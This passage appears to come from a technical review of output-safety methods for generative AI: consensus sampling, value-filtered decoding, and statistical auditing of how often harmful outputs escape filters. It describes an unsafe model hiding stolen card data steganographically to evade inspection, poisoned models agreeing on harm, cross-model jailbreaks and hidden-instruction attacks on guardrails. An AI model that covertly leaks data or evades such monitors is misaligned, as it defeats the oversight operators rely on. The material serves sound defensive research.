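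The limit of R times the baseline holds even if Z is unknown. An operator who knows Z can replace R with the average number of rounds per request, which is (1 − (1 − Z)^R)/Z. The next table gives both limits as multiples of the baseline.

| Rounds (R) | Limit if Z is unknown | Abstention, Z = 0.2 | Limit, Z = 0.2 | Abstention, Z = 0.02 | Limit, Z = 0.02 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1 | 80% | 1.0 | 98% | 1.0 |
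| 5 | 5 | 33% | 3.4 | 90% | 4.8 |
| 20 | 20 | 1.2% | 4.9 | 67% | 17 |
| 100 | 100 | Practically 0% | 5.0 | 13% | 43 |

The limit for a known Z is the share of requests answered divided by Z, so it rises in proportion to that share. Kalai and colleagues prove that no other sampler can offer a better trade-off between answering and risk. A sampler that always answers but differs from a consensus sampler with unlimited rounds must give some output a probability above A/Z. That output might be the harmful one, and the s models that assign it the lowest probabilities might be the safe ones. The safe models' average risk is then A, so the sampler's risk is more than 1/Z times this baseline. The same argument applies to a sampler that sometimes abstains, with A/Z and 1/Z each multiplied by the share of requests it answers.

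### Harm that no inspector can see

The method is meant for harm that is invisible in the output. For example, a model could use steganography to hide a stolen credit card number in an ordinary picture of a horse. Some steganographic schemes hide the message so well that no practical test of the picture can reveal it. An ordinary filter would pass such pictures as often as clean ones (m = g), so a redrawing loop would release them in the same proportion as the model produced them.

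Comparing the models' probabilities can still expose the picture, because the model that hid the message assigns the picture a far higher probability than the others do. In a talk with the same title as the paper, Kalai (2025) described this comparison as something "humans can't do".

The proof also limits how much information an unsafe model can pass through an answer. Kalai and colleagues show that the sampler is equivalent to one that draws R outputs from the safe models and lets the unsafe models influence only which output it releases or whether it abstains. This choice among R + 1 options can carry at most log₂(R + 1) bits, or 4.4 bits for R = 20. A 20-digit card number takes about 67 bits to encode, so leaking one would take at least 16 answers.

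Kalai and colleagues tested the method with Janus-Pro-7B, an open model that generates images. For each of 30 prompts, two sources were ordinary copies of the model, and a third hid a fictitious card number in its images. A decoder recovered the number from all 150 altered images. Picking a source at random would release an altered image a third of the time, but consensus sampling with s = 2 never released one. It abstained on 37% of prompts with one round, 23% with two, 10% with three and none with four.

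With only 30 prompts, the true rate of altered images could be as high as 12% at the 95% confidence level, although in theory it should be near zero. The two ordinary sources were identical, and the third assigned zero probability to every image but its own, so Z was one half. The expected abstention rate at four rounds was therefore about 6%, and it was partly luck that none occurred. Kalai and colleagues call the experiment a sanity check. Because the safe sources were copies of one model, it didn't test whether different safe models agree often enough for the method to be useful.

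### When safe models don't overlap

The overlap between two models is the sum, over all outputs, of the lower of the two probabilities. It is 1 if the models are identical and 0 if they never produce the same output. With three models, two of them safe, Z is at least half the overlap between the safe ones, whatever the third model does. If that overlap is 0.2, the abstention rate is at most 0.9^R, which is about 12% for R = 20.

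Small differences in style can leave two sources with almost no overlap on long texts. Kalai and colleagues ran a simulation with strings of 64 random bits, in which one safe source made each bit a 1 half the time and the other did so 52% of the time. These sources overlap by about 87%. With the same slight bias, the overlap would be about 11% for 6,400 bits and less than one in a million for 64,000. Overlap may shrink more slowly in real text, because a model given the first half of a text in one punctuation style will probably continue in that style. But Kalai and colleagues cite experiments in which even models trained by identical methods overlapped very little.

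Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) encountered the problem with real language models in *Defense via Consensus*. They trained two copies of Qwen3-8B to end each response with a joke, but trained one to begin with "Eagle:" and the other with "Topaz:". Consensus sampling abstained on all 64 requests, because each copy almost always opened with a word that the other would hardly ever use.

Checking agreement at every token worked much better. Narang and colleagues took the lower of the two copies' probabilities for each possible next token, rescaled them to add up to 1, and drew the next token from the result. Of 320 responses, 305 kept the joke and none had either opening word. However, rescaling weakens the limit on risk. If the lower probabilities add up to 0.9 at each token, rescaling can raise the probability of a harmful 100-token text to about 38,000 times what either model gives it.

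Overlap is easier to get when answers are short or tightly specified, such as yes or no, or a chemical formula. Kalai and colleagues also suggest having one small, trusted model write all the answers, with short hints from larger models. They leave most of this to future work.

Too much similarity is also a problem if the models share a fault. In one of Narang and colleagues' tests, a quorum of three out of four models had to agree on each token. As the number of models trained on bad medical advice rose from one to three, the number of harmful responses out of 80 rose from 1 to 13 and then 36. To plant a hidden trigger for bad behavior, an attacker would have to put it in more than k − s models. But some jailbreaks, prompts that defeat safety training, already work on many models, and consensus sampling gives little protection against those.

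### What happens if the sampler never abstains

Cui, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI*, objected that consensus sampling abstains too often to be useful. Their version always releases something. If all R rounds fail, it picks one of the rejected outputs, using the acceptance probabilities and the models' probabilities it has already calculated. This adds a term to the limit on risk:

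risk ≤ R × baseline + (1 − Z)^R × ρ

where ρ is the chance that an output released this way is harmful. Cui and colleagues treat the added term as negligible because it shrinks exponentially as R grows. For a fixed R, it can be far larger than the first term. With a baseline of one in a million, R = 20 and Z = 0.2, the first term is 20 in a million. If half of the forced outputs are harmful, the second is about 5,800 in a million.

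Cui and colleagues compared the two methods on simulated groups of models, using probabilities from three Qwen models. When unsafe models were a minority, consensus sampling abstained on 72% of requests and released an output from a safe model on 20%. The new method released an output from a safe model on 83%. They report this as a large improvement in safety, but the figures imply that outputs from unsafe models rose from 8% to 17% of requests, while falling from 28% to 17% of released outputs. These percentages are not escape rates, because an unsafe model can also produce a harmless output.

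### Redrawing one token at a time

Unlike consensus sampling, which needs several models, value-filtered decoding needs only one, plus a filter that assesses unfinished text. Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues designed the method to improve safety while leaving most safe responses unchanged (*Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, 2026).

Before keeping a token, the system estimates the text's value, which is the probability that the response will turn out safe if the model continues as usual. If the value is below a threshold c, the system discards the token and draws others, up to a cap (40 candidates in the main experiments), until one reaches the threshold. If all the candidates fail, it keeps the one with the highest value, so it never abstains.

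If the values were exact and the system could draw as many candidates as it needed, harmful responses would never get through. A finished response has a value of either 0 or 1, so the filter would reject the last token of any harmful one. The system would also never get stuck after the first accepted token. The value of the text so far is the average of its values after each possible next token, so at least one next token must keep the value the same or raise it.

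In practice, the values are estimates. Einbinder and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict safety from the language model's internal state. They trained it on responses to 5,000 prompts, 16 or 24 per prompt, which another model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, had labelled as safe or unsafe.

### A guarantee about needless interventions

Einbinder and colleagues' main guarantee concerns responses that would have been safe without the filter. Even a safe response can look dangerous partway through, and the filter may then change it for no reason. For exact values and a prompt whose responses are safe with probability p, they prove that

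chance of changing a safe response ≤ c(1 − p) / ((1 − c)p)

The proof tracks the odds of harm, (1 − V)/V, where V is the current value, as a safe response is generated. The ratio of these odds to their starting level, (1 − p)/p, behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game, where the expected next amount equals the current one whatever has happened so far. A gambler who starts with 1 and can't go into debt has at most a 1/λ chance of ever reaching λ. The value falls below c only if the ratio rises above (1 − c)p/(c(1 − p)), so the chance of this is at most c(1 − p)/((1 − c)p).

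If 90% of responses to a prompt are safe, a threshold of 0.5 changes at most 11% of the safe ones, and a threshold of 0.8 changes at most 44%.

Estimation errors can invalidate this proof, so Einbinder and colleagues set the threshold using held-out safe responses. The filter then changes at most a chosen share α of safe responses on average, however poor the estimates are. This limits the false alarm rate for whole responses but not the miss rate. Even an estimator that assigned values at random would satisfy the guarantee, and the filter would then change harmful responses no more often than safe ones.

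### What the filter achieved

On HH-RLHF, a set of prompts that includes many harmful requests, 84% of responses were harmless without the filter. The next table shows how the results changed with α when up to 40 candidates were allowed per token.

| Allowed share of safe responses changed (α) | Harmless | Helpful | All responses left unchanged | Responses where every candidate failed at some token |
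|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 83% | 50% | 83% | 0.5% |
| 25% | 89.5% | 47.5% | 64% | 1.5% |
| 45% | 93.5% | 45% | 44% | 4.5% |
| 65% | 96% | 43% | 31% | 9.5% |
| 85% | 96% | 42% | 13% | 68% |

At α = 5%, the filter left most responses unchanged but made no measurable difference to safety. At α = 65%, it removed about three-quarters of the harmful responses and changed more than two-thirds of all responses. The loss of helpfulness is partly intended, because the measure counts refusing a dangerous request as unhelpful.

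The share of harmless responses also rose on two other sets of prompts, from 76% to 93.5% on PKU-SafeRLHF (α = 85%) and from 86% to 92.5% on BeaverTails (α = 65%). The standard errors were about two percentage points.

These results may overstate how well the filter works, because the same model labelled its training data and judged the final responses. Any harm that this model overlooks would be missing from both the filter's training and the measured failures. People disagreed with the model on 8.6% of 280 responses, which is larger than the share of harmful responses that remained in the best results.

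The last column gives the share of requests the system would refuse if it abstained whenever all candidates failed. At α = 85%, most of those refusals would be unnecessary, since 96% of all responses were harmless.

An intervention can also make a safe response harmful. When asked about making Molotov cocktails, the unfiltered model declined and suggested learning about history instead. With the filter on, the response began the same way but then started to describe how to make one. This can happen because replacing one token changes the text that follows, and a token that passes the threshold can still lead to harm.

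### What each guarantee covers

| | Consensus sampling | Value-filtered decoding |
|---|---|---|
| What the proof limits | Harmful outputs released | Safe responses changed |
| The limit | R times the average risk of the safest s models | A share α chosen by the operator |
| Does it hold for each request? | Yes | With estimated values, only on average |
| What it requires | At least s models with low risk | Held-out safe responses typical of the traffic |
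| If nothing passes | Abstains | Keeps the highest-valued token |

Consensus sampling's limit applies to each request separately, including one that an attacker has chosen. But the limit is a multiple of the safe models' risk on that same request, and that risk is high for a jailbreak that works on all of them. The operator also needs separate evidence of how low the risk is, because the proof doesn't establish it.

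Risk accumulates over many requests. With a baseline of one in a million and R = 20, a million requests would produce at most 20 harmful outputs on average. An attacker who sent the same request 10,000 times would have at most a 20% chance of getting any harmful output. Resending a request after each abstention is equivalent to raising R, so five attempts with R = 4 have the same limit as one attempt with R = 20.

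For value-filtered decoding, an α of 5% means the filter should change at most about 500 of every 10,000 safe responses. Those 500 could all concern one subject, such as medicine, because the guarantee is an average over all traffic. The guarantee may also fail if the traffic later differs from the held-out responses.

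## Auditing a loop: how to bound the rate of missed harm

Consensus sampling and value-filtered decoding both come with proofs, but an operator can't use either proof to work out how many harmful outputs a system has already released. To estimate that number, someone has to examine a sample of the released outputs.

Suppose an operator runs 100,000 requests from the invented pool through a loop with no cap on attempts. The loop releases 100,000 outputs, 1,830 of them harmful. The operator knows which attempt produced each output but not which outputs are harmful, and can pay for 3,000 reviews.

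### Why the filter's own record is not enough

An auditor can learn almost nothing from the filter's pass rate about how often harmful outputs get through. In the 1,000-request example, the filter passed half of all outputs, and 4% of those it passed were harmful. A filter that passed half of all outputs at random would have the same pass rate, but 40% of the outputs it passed would be harmful.

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes an AI agent that took food and drink orders for a Singapore coffee brand. An automatic gate decided whether each test conversation had failed. It reported no failures in 100 conversations, but human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in them, such as mishandled order confirmations.

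A language model had also scored the conversations, and it often flagged such faults. In a set of 220 conversations, it noted possible bugs in 125. Of these notes, 114 described faults in the order or its confirmation, but the scoring form had no category for them, so the model marked 113 as "brand voice" problems. None of the notes affected the gate, which checked only for crashes, missing replies and violations of a few fixed rules.

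An audit needs a check that is separate from the filter and better at recognizing harm. The check could be a review by trained people with plenty of time or, for code, a much larger set of tests. A second language model is a weaker choice because its errors may overlap with the filter's.

The auditors also shouldn't see the filter's verdict. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) had people check an automatic judge using a form that displayed the judge's answer, and acknowledges that this would pull their labels toward that answer. Auditors who know that every output has passed a filter may expect to find no harm, so the operator could mix in some rejected outputs and leave them out of the count.

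### What a clean sample proves

Suppose the operator of another loop draws 3,000 released outputs at random and the auditors find no harm. If a share p of all releases were harmful, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)^3000. That chance is 5% when p is 0.1%, so if more than 0.1% of releases were harmful, fewer than one such audit in twenty would find no harm. The operator can therefore report, with 95% confidence, that at most 0.1% of releases are harmful.

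For n clean outputs, the limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. It is a special case of the Clopper-Pearson bound, which also covers audits that find some harm. If k of n outputs are harmful, the upper limit is the value of p at which the chance of finding k or fewer is 5%:

Σ C(n, i) pⁱ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summed over i from 0 to k

| Harmful outputs found | Upper limit, 300 audited | Upper limit, 3,000 audited |
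|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.10% |
| 1 | 1.6% | 0.16% |
| 2 | 2.1% | 0.21% |
| 5 | 3.5% | 0.35% |
| 10 | 5.6% | 0.56% |

The limit depends on the confidence level as well as the counts. *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) gives a limit of 0.8% for no failures in 300, because it uses 90% confidence.

The operator must choose the sample size before seeing any results. Adding reviews until the limit looks good enough is the same mistake as retesting a drug batch until it passes. The formula also assumes independent trials, so 3,000 outputs from ten requests don't count as 3,000 trials when estimating the rate for traffic in general. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined rates at or near zero that AI developers had reported. One came from repeated runs of a single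 task, and another counted tasks on which the model had up to 30 attempts, so neither count can be used directly in the formula.

Even a valid clean result may be weak evidence that a system has improved. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers using a test of 520 prompts to tell a harm rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%. A clean result is 77% as likely at the higher rate as at the lower one, so it does little to distinguish them. The test would need about 4,600 prompts to make a clean result ten times as likely at the lower rate. If the rates were 1% and 0.5%, 458 prompts would be enough.

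### Sampling by attempt number

In the loop with 1,830 escapes, a random sample of 3,000 releases would contain about 55 harmful outputs. Only about 49 of the 3,000 reviews would go to outputs that passed on the third attempt or later, although those outputs account for nearly four-fifths of the escapes. The operator can do better by sampling each group separately. The next table shows a typical result, assuming for now that the auditors make no mistakes.

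| Attempt at which the output passed | Released | Audited | Found harmful | Estimated escapes | Upper limit on escapes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| First | 96,171 | 2,000 | 4 | 192 | 520 |
| Second | 2,197 | 500 | 40 | 176 | 240 |
| Third or later | 1,632 | 500 | 443 | 1,446 | 1,490 |
| All | 100,000 | 3,000 | 487 | 1,814 | 2,250 |

Each estimate is the harmful share of the group's sample multiplied by the number of outputs released in that group. The sum, 1,814, is close to the true count of 1,830. Pooling the samples without weighting them by the number of outputs released in each group would give a harmful rate of 16% (487 out of 3,000), nearly nine times the true rate.

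Sampling by attempt cuts the standard error of the total from about 240 escapes to about 100. A random sample would need roughly five times as many reviews to be as precise. A standard rule divides the reviews in proportion to each group's size times √(p(1 − p)), where p is the harmful share expected in that group. Here it gives about 2,400 reviews to first attempts, 320 to second attempts and 280 to the rest. First attempts still need most of the reviews because a small error in estimating their harmful share applies to 96,000 outputs.

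To get an upper limit for the whole loop, the operator can divide the 5% risk of error equally among the three groups. Each group then gets a Clopper-Pearson limit at 98.3% confidence, and the sum of the limits holds with at least 95% confidence. This method is conservative because all three groups are unlikely to be at their limits together. The total of 2,250 is only slightly better than the limit of about 2,290 from a random sample. Adding 1.645 standard errors to the estimate gives a smaller upper limit of about 1,980, but is less reliable when one group has only four known escapes.

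Disagreement between models, like the attempt number, can help locate errors. *The record is part of the task* (2026) had one model classify aviation safety reports from the full narrative and another from a short synopsis. Reviewing their disagreements caught more of the synopsis model's errors than reviewing the cases where it was least confident, at every review budget from 1% to 30% of the reports. But when the models agreed, they were still wrong 6.9% of the time. An audit limited to disagreements would miss all of those errors, so every group needs some random sampling.

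### Correcting for auditors who make mistakes

Auditors also miss harm and raise false alarms. Suppose they flag a share d of harmful outputs and a share f of harmless ones. If the true harmful share is r, the share they flag is

a = dr + f(1 − r)

Solving for r gives the Rogan-Gladen formula, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

r = (a − f)/(d − f)

For example, suppose auditors catch 80% of harmful outputs and wrongly flag 1% of harmless ones. They review a random sample of 3,000 outputs and flag 75, or 2.5%. The corrected share of harmful outputs is (2.5 − 1)/(80 − 1), or 1.9%. About 29 of the 75 flags are probably false alarms, and the auditors have probably missed about 11 harmful outputs.

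The auditors' error rates are themselves estimates, from examples whose correct labels are known. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that allows for this. If the examples include n₁ harmful and n₀ harmless outputs and the audit covers n, the variance of the corrected share is approximately

[a(1 − a)/n + (1 − r)²f(1 − f)/n₀ + r²d(1 − d)/n₁] / (d − f)²

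With 100 harmful and 400 harmless examples, the 95% interval for the corrected share runs from about 0.5% to 3.3%. Nearly three-quarters of the variance comes from uncertainty about the false alarm rate. Using 4,000 harmless examples would narrow the interval to between 1.1% and 2.7%. Lee and colleagues recommend starting with a small pilot, then dividing the remaining labels between the two groups to make the interval as short as possible. Here, that means about 13 harmless examples for every harmful one.

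The correction works badly when harm is rarer than false alarms. Among the 2,000 first-attempt outputs in the stratified audit, the same auditors would flag about 23, of which about 20 would be harmless. If they happened to flag only 17, the corrected harmful share would be negative. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* had only three labelled examples of one kind for one of its catalogs, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a classifier with a 3.2% false alarm rate and set the corrected rate to zero whenever the raw rate was below 3.2%.

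A simple way to remove false alarms is to have a more careful reviewer check every flagged output. If this removes them all, f is zero and the formula reduces to a/d. For example, if the auditors who made the 487 finds in the stratified audit had caught 90% of harm in every group, the estimate would rise from 1,814 escapes to about 2,016.

No formula can correct an audit whose checker never flags anything. For the ordering agent's gate, a was zero, so the corrected rate could not be above zero, even though there were 23 known defects.

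An automatic judge can examine every release, and people can then label a small random sample. The PPI++ method combines the two by adjusting the rate people found by a fraction of the difference between the judge's rate on all outputs and its rate on the labelled ones. In simulations in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), PPI++ remained reliable with weak judges, while the Rogan-Gladen formula became unstable because it divides by d − f, which is small for such judges. Lee and colleagues counter that methods like PPI++ can be biased if the labelled outputs differ from the traffic, whereas Rogan-Gladen stays valid as long as the judge's error rates don't change.

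Those rates often change with the model being judged. Fiedler measured a judge's quality by d − f, which is 0 for random guessing and 1 for perfect judgment. When Mistral Large judged answers to biology questions, it scored 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 on those from Gemma 3 12B. Correcting one model's score with the judge's error rates on the other model's answers made the better model look worse, with apparent confidence. An operator who changes the generator therefore can't assume that the old correction still applies.

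### Two reviewers and capture-recapture

Two reviewers can estimate how much harm they both missed without having any examples with known correct labels. Suppose they separately read the same sample. One finds 30 harmful outputs, the other finds 24, and 18 are on both lists. The second reviewer found 18 of the first reviewer's 30, or 60%. If the second reviewer also found 60% of all the harmful outputs, the sample contains 24/0.6 = 40 of them. The two reviewers found 36 between them, so they both missed about four.

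In general, if one reviewer finds a harmful outputs, the other finds b, and both find c of the same ones, the estimated total is ab/c. Klazar (2025), in *Cardinalities in proofreading*, attributes this argument to the mathematician George Pólya, who applied it to two proofreaders. Ecologists use the same calculation, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations by marking the animals in one catch and counting how many reappear in a second. Chapman's variant, (a + 1)(b + 1)/(c + 1) − 1, gives 39.8 here. According to *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), software engineers have used capture-recapture since work by Eick and colleagues to estimate how many defects remain after an inspection.

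The estimate is valid only if the reviewers' misses are independent. Suppose the sample contains 60 harmful outputs, and 20 of them are of a kind that neither reviewer recognizes. Of the other 40, the first reviewer finds 75% and the second 60%, independently. They again find 30 and 24, with 18 in common, so the estimate is again 40, just as it would be if the other 20 didn't exist. The estimate is also too low, though by less, whenever some outputs are harder than others for both reviewers, because both tend to find the same easy ones, which increases the overlap. The estimate is then best read as a minimum.

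False alarms cause the opposite error, because they lengthen one reviewer's list without adding to the overlap. If the first reviewer's list also contained six harmless outputs, the estimate would rise to 36 × 24/18 = 48. The estimate is also too high if the reviewers look for different things. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) found that human and AI reviewers of scientific papers mostly criticized different paragraphs. With so little overlap, the formula would give a very large estimate, whether or not that many faults existed.

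Zhang and colleagues report the counts the formula needs for the ordering agent. Two people reviewed 80 conversations and found defects in 15 and 9 of them, with 8 in common. The formula gives a total of 17 defective conversations, one more than the 16 the reviewers found between them. But both reviewers used the same list of defect types, so they could easily have missed the same things, and 17 may be too low.

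### Planted test cases

An operator can measure a miss rate directly by planting outputs known to be harmful and counting how many get through. If a filter passes 5 of 100 planted cases, the estimated miss rate is 5%, with a Clopper-Pearson upper limit of 10%. The planted cases should go through the whole system, not just the classifier. The ordering agent's scoring model would have detected many planted faults, but only a test of the complete system would have shown that its notes had no effect on the gate.

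Planted cases also show which kinds of harm a checker misses. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) inserted 177 errors into astrophysics papers and 180 into machine learning papers. The best reviewing system for astrophysics found 71% of the errors, and the best for machine learning found 81%. Two open models trained to review machine learning papers found less than 3% in either set. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), two models reviewed manuscripts with 145 planted errors. Neither found any of the errors that reversed a trend, such as a statement that a quantity rose when it had fallen. Capture-recapture with these two models would have left out every such error.

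The overall miss rate depends on the mix of planted cases. Suppose a filter misses 2% of planted insults and 30% of planted weapons instructions. If 90% of the real harm is insults and the rest is weapons instructions, the average miss rate is 4.8%, but if the two are equally common, it is 16%. The operator should measure each kind separately and weight the results by how often each occurs in real traffic, if that is known.

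Planted cases can't reveal a kind of harm that nobody thought to plant. They may also be easier to detect than real escapes, which have already passed the filter. To measure how well auditors detect escapes, the operator should plant only harmful outputs that the filter has passed. Even these won't include harms that both the filter and whoever labelled the examples fail to recognize.

### Estimating very rare harm

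Auditing a random sample of releases is an inefficient way to study harm that occurs once in 100,000 outputs. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) studied rare harm one request at a time, without a filter. They sent 313 harmful requests to five small open models. Each model answered each request once at temperature 0, then 10,000 times at temperature 1, and a language model judged every answer.

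| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one draw at temperature 0 | Requests with at least one in 10,000 draws |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Repeated draws increased the number of requests with a harmful answer by a factor of 6 to 60. So the harmful share h is small but not zero for many requests that a single test would classify as safe. The percentages depend heavily on the judge. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, 63% of perfectly safe requests would appear to have at least one harmful answer.

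Drawing 10,000 answers per request is slow, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They drew answers from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, which produces harmful text much more often, and corrected for the difference. If the unsafe version is 10,000 times as likely as the original to write a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as 1/10,000 of a harmful answer. For k answers x₁, …, xₖ from the unsafe version, the estimate is

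h ≈ (1/k) Σ H(xᵢ) p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

where H is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, p is the original model's probability of writing the answer, and q is the unsafe version's. On average this gives the correct value of h, provided the unsafe version can produce every harmful answer that the original can.

Angell and colleagues made the unsafe version by altering the model's internal activity to weaken its tendency to refuse. If the two versions differ too much, a few answers with very large weights can dominate the estimate. To prevent this, the researchers could blend the two versions' probabilities, or let the unsafe version write only the first few tokens and the original write the rest. They chose the settings using a tenth of the requests.

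The estimates mostly agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary draws but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples. 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The comparison is weaker for rarer harm. Ten harmful answers in 10,000 draws give an estimated rate of 0.1%, with a 95% interval from 0.05% to 0.18%. Angell and colleagues also left out requests for which the ordinary draws had produced no harm. They report one estimate of five in a trillion, which no feasible number of ordinary draws could confirm.

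An estimate can also be far too low if the unsafe version rarely produces a kind of harm that the original produces. Most samples would then contain none of it, and nothing would show that it was missing. The method requires access to the model's weights, so an operator who rents a model from another company usually can't use it.

Each estimate applies only to the exact wording of the request. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok 3, write 25 paraphrases for each of 309 requests. For one request, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Llama 3.1 8B rose from about one in eight million to 28% after rewording. On a subset of 100 requests, 100 draws per wording from that model produced at least one harmful answer for 11% of the original wordings and 61% of the riskiest paraphrases.

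They used the distribution of these estimates to predict the worst case among new requests. If F(t) is the share of requests whose harm probability is at most t, the chance that at least one of n new requests exceeds t is 1 − F(t)^n. For instance, if 1% of requests exceed t, there is a 63% chance that at least one of the next 100 will. Predictions from 30% of the paraphrases matched results from the other 70% well. However, the random split probably put paraphrases of the same request in both groups, which would make the test easier than predicting the risk of entirely new requests.

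Importance sampling could also measure escapes from a loop. If H is 1 only for answers that are both harmful and passed by the filter, the method estimates hm, the one-draw escape rate for that request. Multiplying hm by the cap K gives an upper bound on the loop's escape rate, subject to error in the estimate. The judge of harm would have to be better than the filter, or the escapes would again go uncounted.

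### Setting the filter's threshold

The methods so far measure escapes from a filter whose settings are fixed. Conformal risk control instead uses labelled examples to choose the filter's threshold so that the average escape rate stays below a target α. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method, and Einbinder and colleagues used it to limit how many safe responses their filter changed.

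Suppose the filter gives each output a risk score and releases those below a threshold. For a system that draws once per request, the procedure is:

1. Collect n requests typical of the traffic, generate one output for each, and have people label the harmful ones.
2. For each possible threshold, count the harmful outputs that would be released.
3. Use the most lenient threshold for which (count + 1)/(n + 1) is at most α.

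*Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) gives an example for wrong answers with n = 300 and α = 6.5%. At most 18 wrong answers in the labelled set may pass, because 19/301 is 6.3% and 20/301 is 6.6%. A target of 0.1% would need at least 999 labelled requests, even if no harmful output passed.

The extra 1 in the count stands for the next request, which we count as an escape. The proof requires the labelled requests and the next one to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival is equally likely. The next request is then no more likely to be an escape than any other of the n + 1. If we knew all n + 1 labels, we could choose a threshold at which at most a share α of them were escapes, so the next one would be an escape with probability at most α. The threshold from step 3 is at least as strict, because step 3 counts the next request as an escape whatever its true label, and a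 stricter threshold cannot add escapes.

This guarantee is weaker than a Clopper-Pearson limit in one respect. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that it holds on average over the possible labelled sets as well as the next request. An unlucky labelled set can therefore produce a threshold whose true escape rate is above α. This is why 999 clean examples are enough for a target of 0.1%, while a limit of 0.1% with 95% confidence requires 2,995.

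The procedure above also limits escapes per request, not per released output. If the filter released half of the answers in the example, up to 12.6% of the released ones could be wrong. Applying the usual method to released outputs alone isn't straightforward, because selecting outputs can destroy the exchangeability that the proof needs (*Selective Conformal Risk Control*, 2025).

Exchangeability also fails when traffic changes after the labelling, for instance because attackers have found a new wording. It fails in a loop too if the threshold was set using single draws, because the second and third draws go mostly to requests whose first output was rejected. A threshold that allows 6.3% of requests to end in an escape with one draw could allow up to 19% with three.

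An operator can restore exchangeability by treating a whole run of the loop as one example. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* similarly treats each problem and its final output as a single unit. But then a second assumption fails, that a stricter threshold never increases the loss. Suppose the first draw is harmless with a risk score of 0.3, and the second is harmful with a score of 0.1. A threshold of 0.4 releases the harmless first draw, but a stricter threshold of 0.2 rejects it and releases the harmful second one. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that without this assumption, the procedure may miss its target by any amount.

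One solution is to generate all K draws for each labelled request and count the request as a failure if any draw is both harmful and below the threshold. A stricter threshold never increases this count, and the loop can't release a harmful output on a request that doesn't count as a failure. The standard procedure therefore works again and bounds the escape rate of the whole loop. But people must label up to K times as many outputs, and the threshold may be stricter than necessary.

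Learn-Then-Test, a related method, tests candidate thresholds in an order fixed beforehand. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) notes that the method's guarantee holds even if escapes don't fall as the threshold gets stricter. An operator could therefore apply it directly to the loop's final outputs. The operator must fix the cap first with any method, because raising it later would invalidate the threshold.

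### When to measure again

A filter's accuracy can vary greatly with the text it checks. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten guardrail models on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 newly written ones. Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate overall, classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones.

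| Guardrail model | Correct on public prompts | Correct on new prompts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% | 51.0% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% |

Young labelled 135 of the 145 new prompts as ones a filter should refuse, so Qwen3Guard's result implies that it missed between 64% and 71% of those 135. The margin of error on the new set is about 8 points, far too small to explain the drop.

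The cause is less clear. The filters may have seen the public prompts in training, but the new prompts were also harder, since many presented a harmful request as ordinary business or research. Some were ambiguous, such as one in which a supposed vendor asks how to get access to a company's vendor database, which an honest vendor might also ask. Young acknowledges that the new prompts may favor attacks expected to succeed. The study tested filters on prompts, so an operator who filters outputs can't use its figures as miss rates.

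Another comparison suggests that the problem extends beyond those 145 prompts. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) tested Qwen3Guard-8B on 13 public datasets, including several with instructions hidden in documents to hijack an AI system. The model's average accuracy was 68%, with a miss rate of 46% and a false alarm rate of 7%. A published miss rate is therefore a poor substitute for one measured on the operator's own traffic.

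Privacy rules sometimes forbid people from reading that traffic. For those cases, Faulkner and colleagues had another model predict whether each of the guardrail's decisions was correct. With examples from other datasets, GPT-5.4 judged up to 79% of Qwen3Guard's decisions correctly, compared with 68% for assuming that the guardrail was always right. But it beat that assumption on only 6 to 8 of the 13 datasets, depending on the version, and different checkers shared some failures. Such predictions can help an operator decide when to abstain, but they can't replace labelled outputs for estimating the escape rate.

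An operator should repeat the audit after any change to the generator, the filter, the cap or the feedback used in retries. Changes in traffic are harder to notice, but the loop's record of draws can help reveal them. If high-harm requests rose from 2% to 20% of the invented pool, the share of requests needing a third draw would rise from 1.6% to 16%, which the operator could see without labelling anything.

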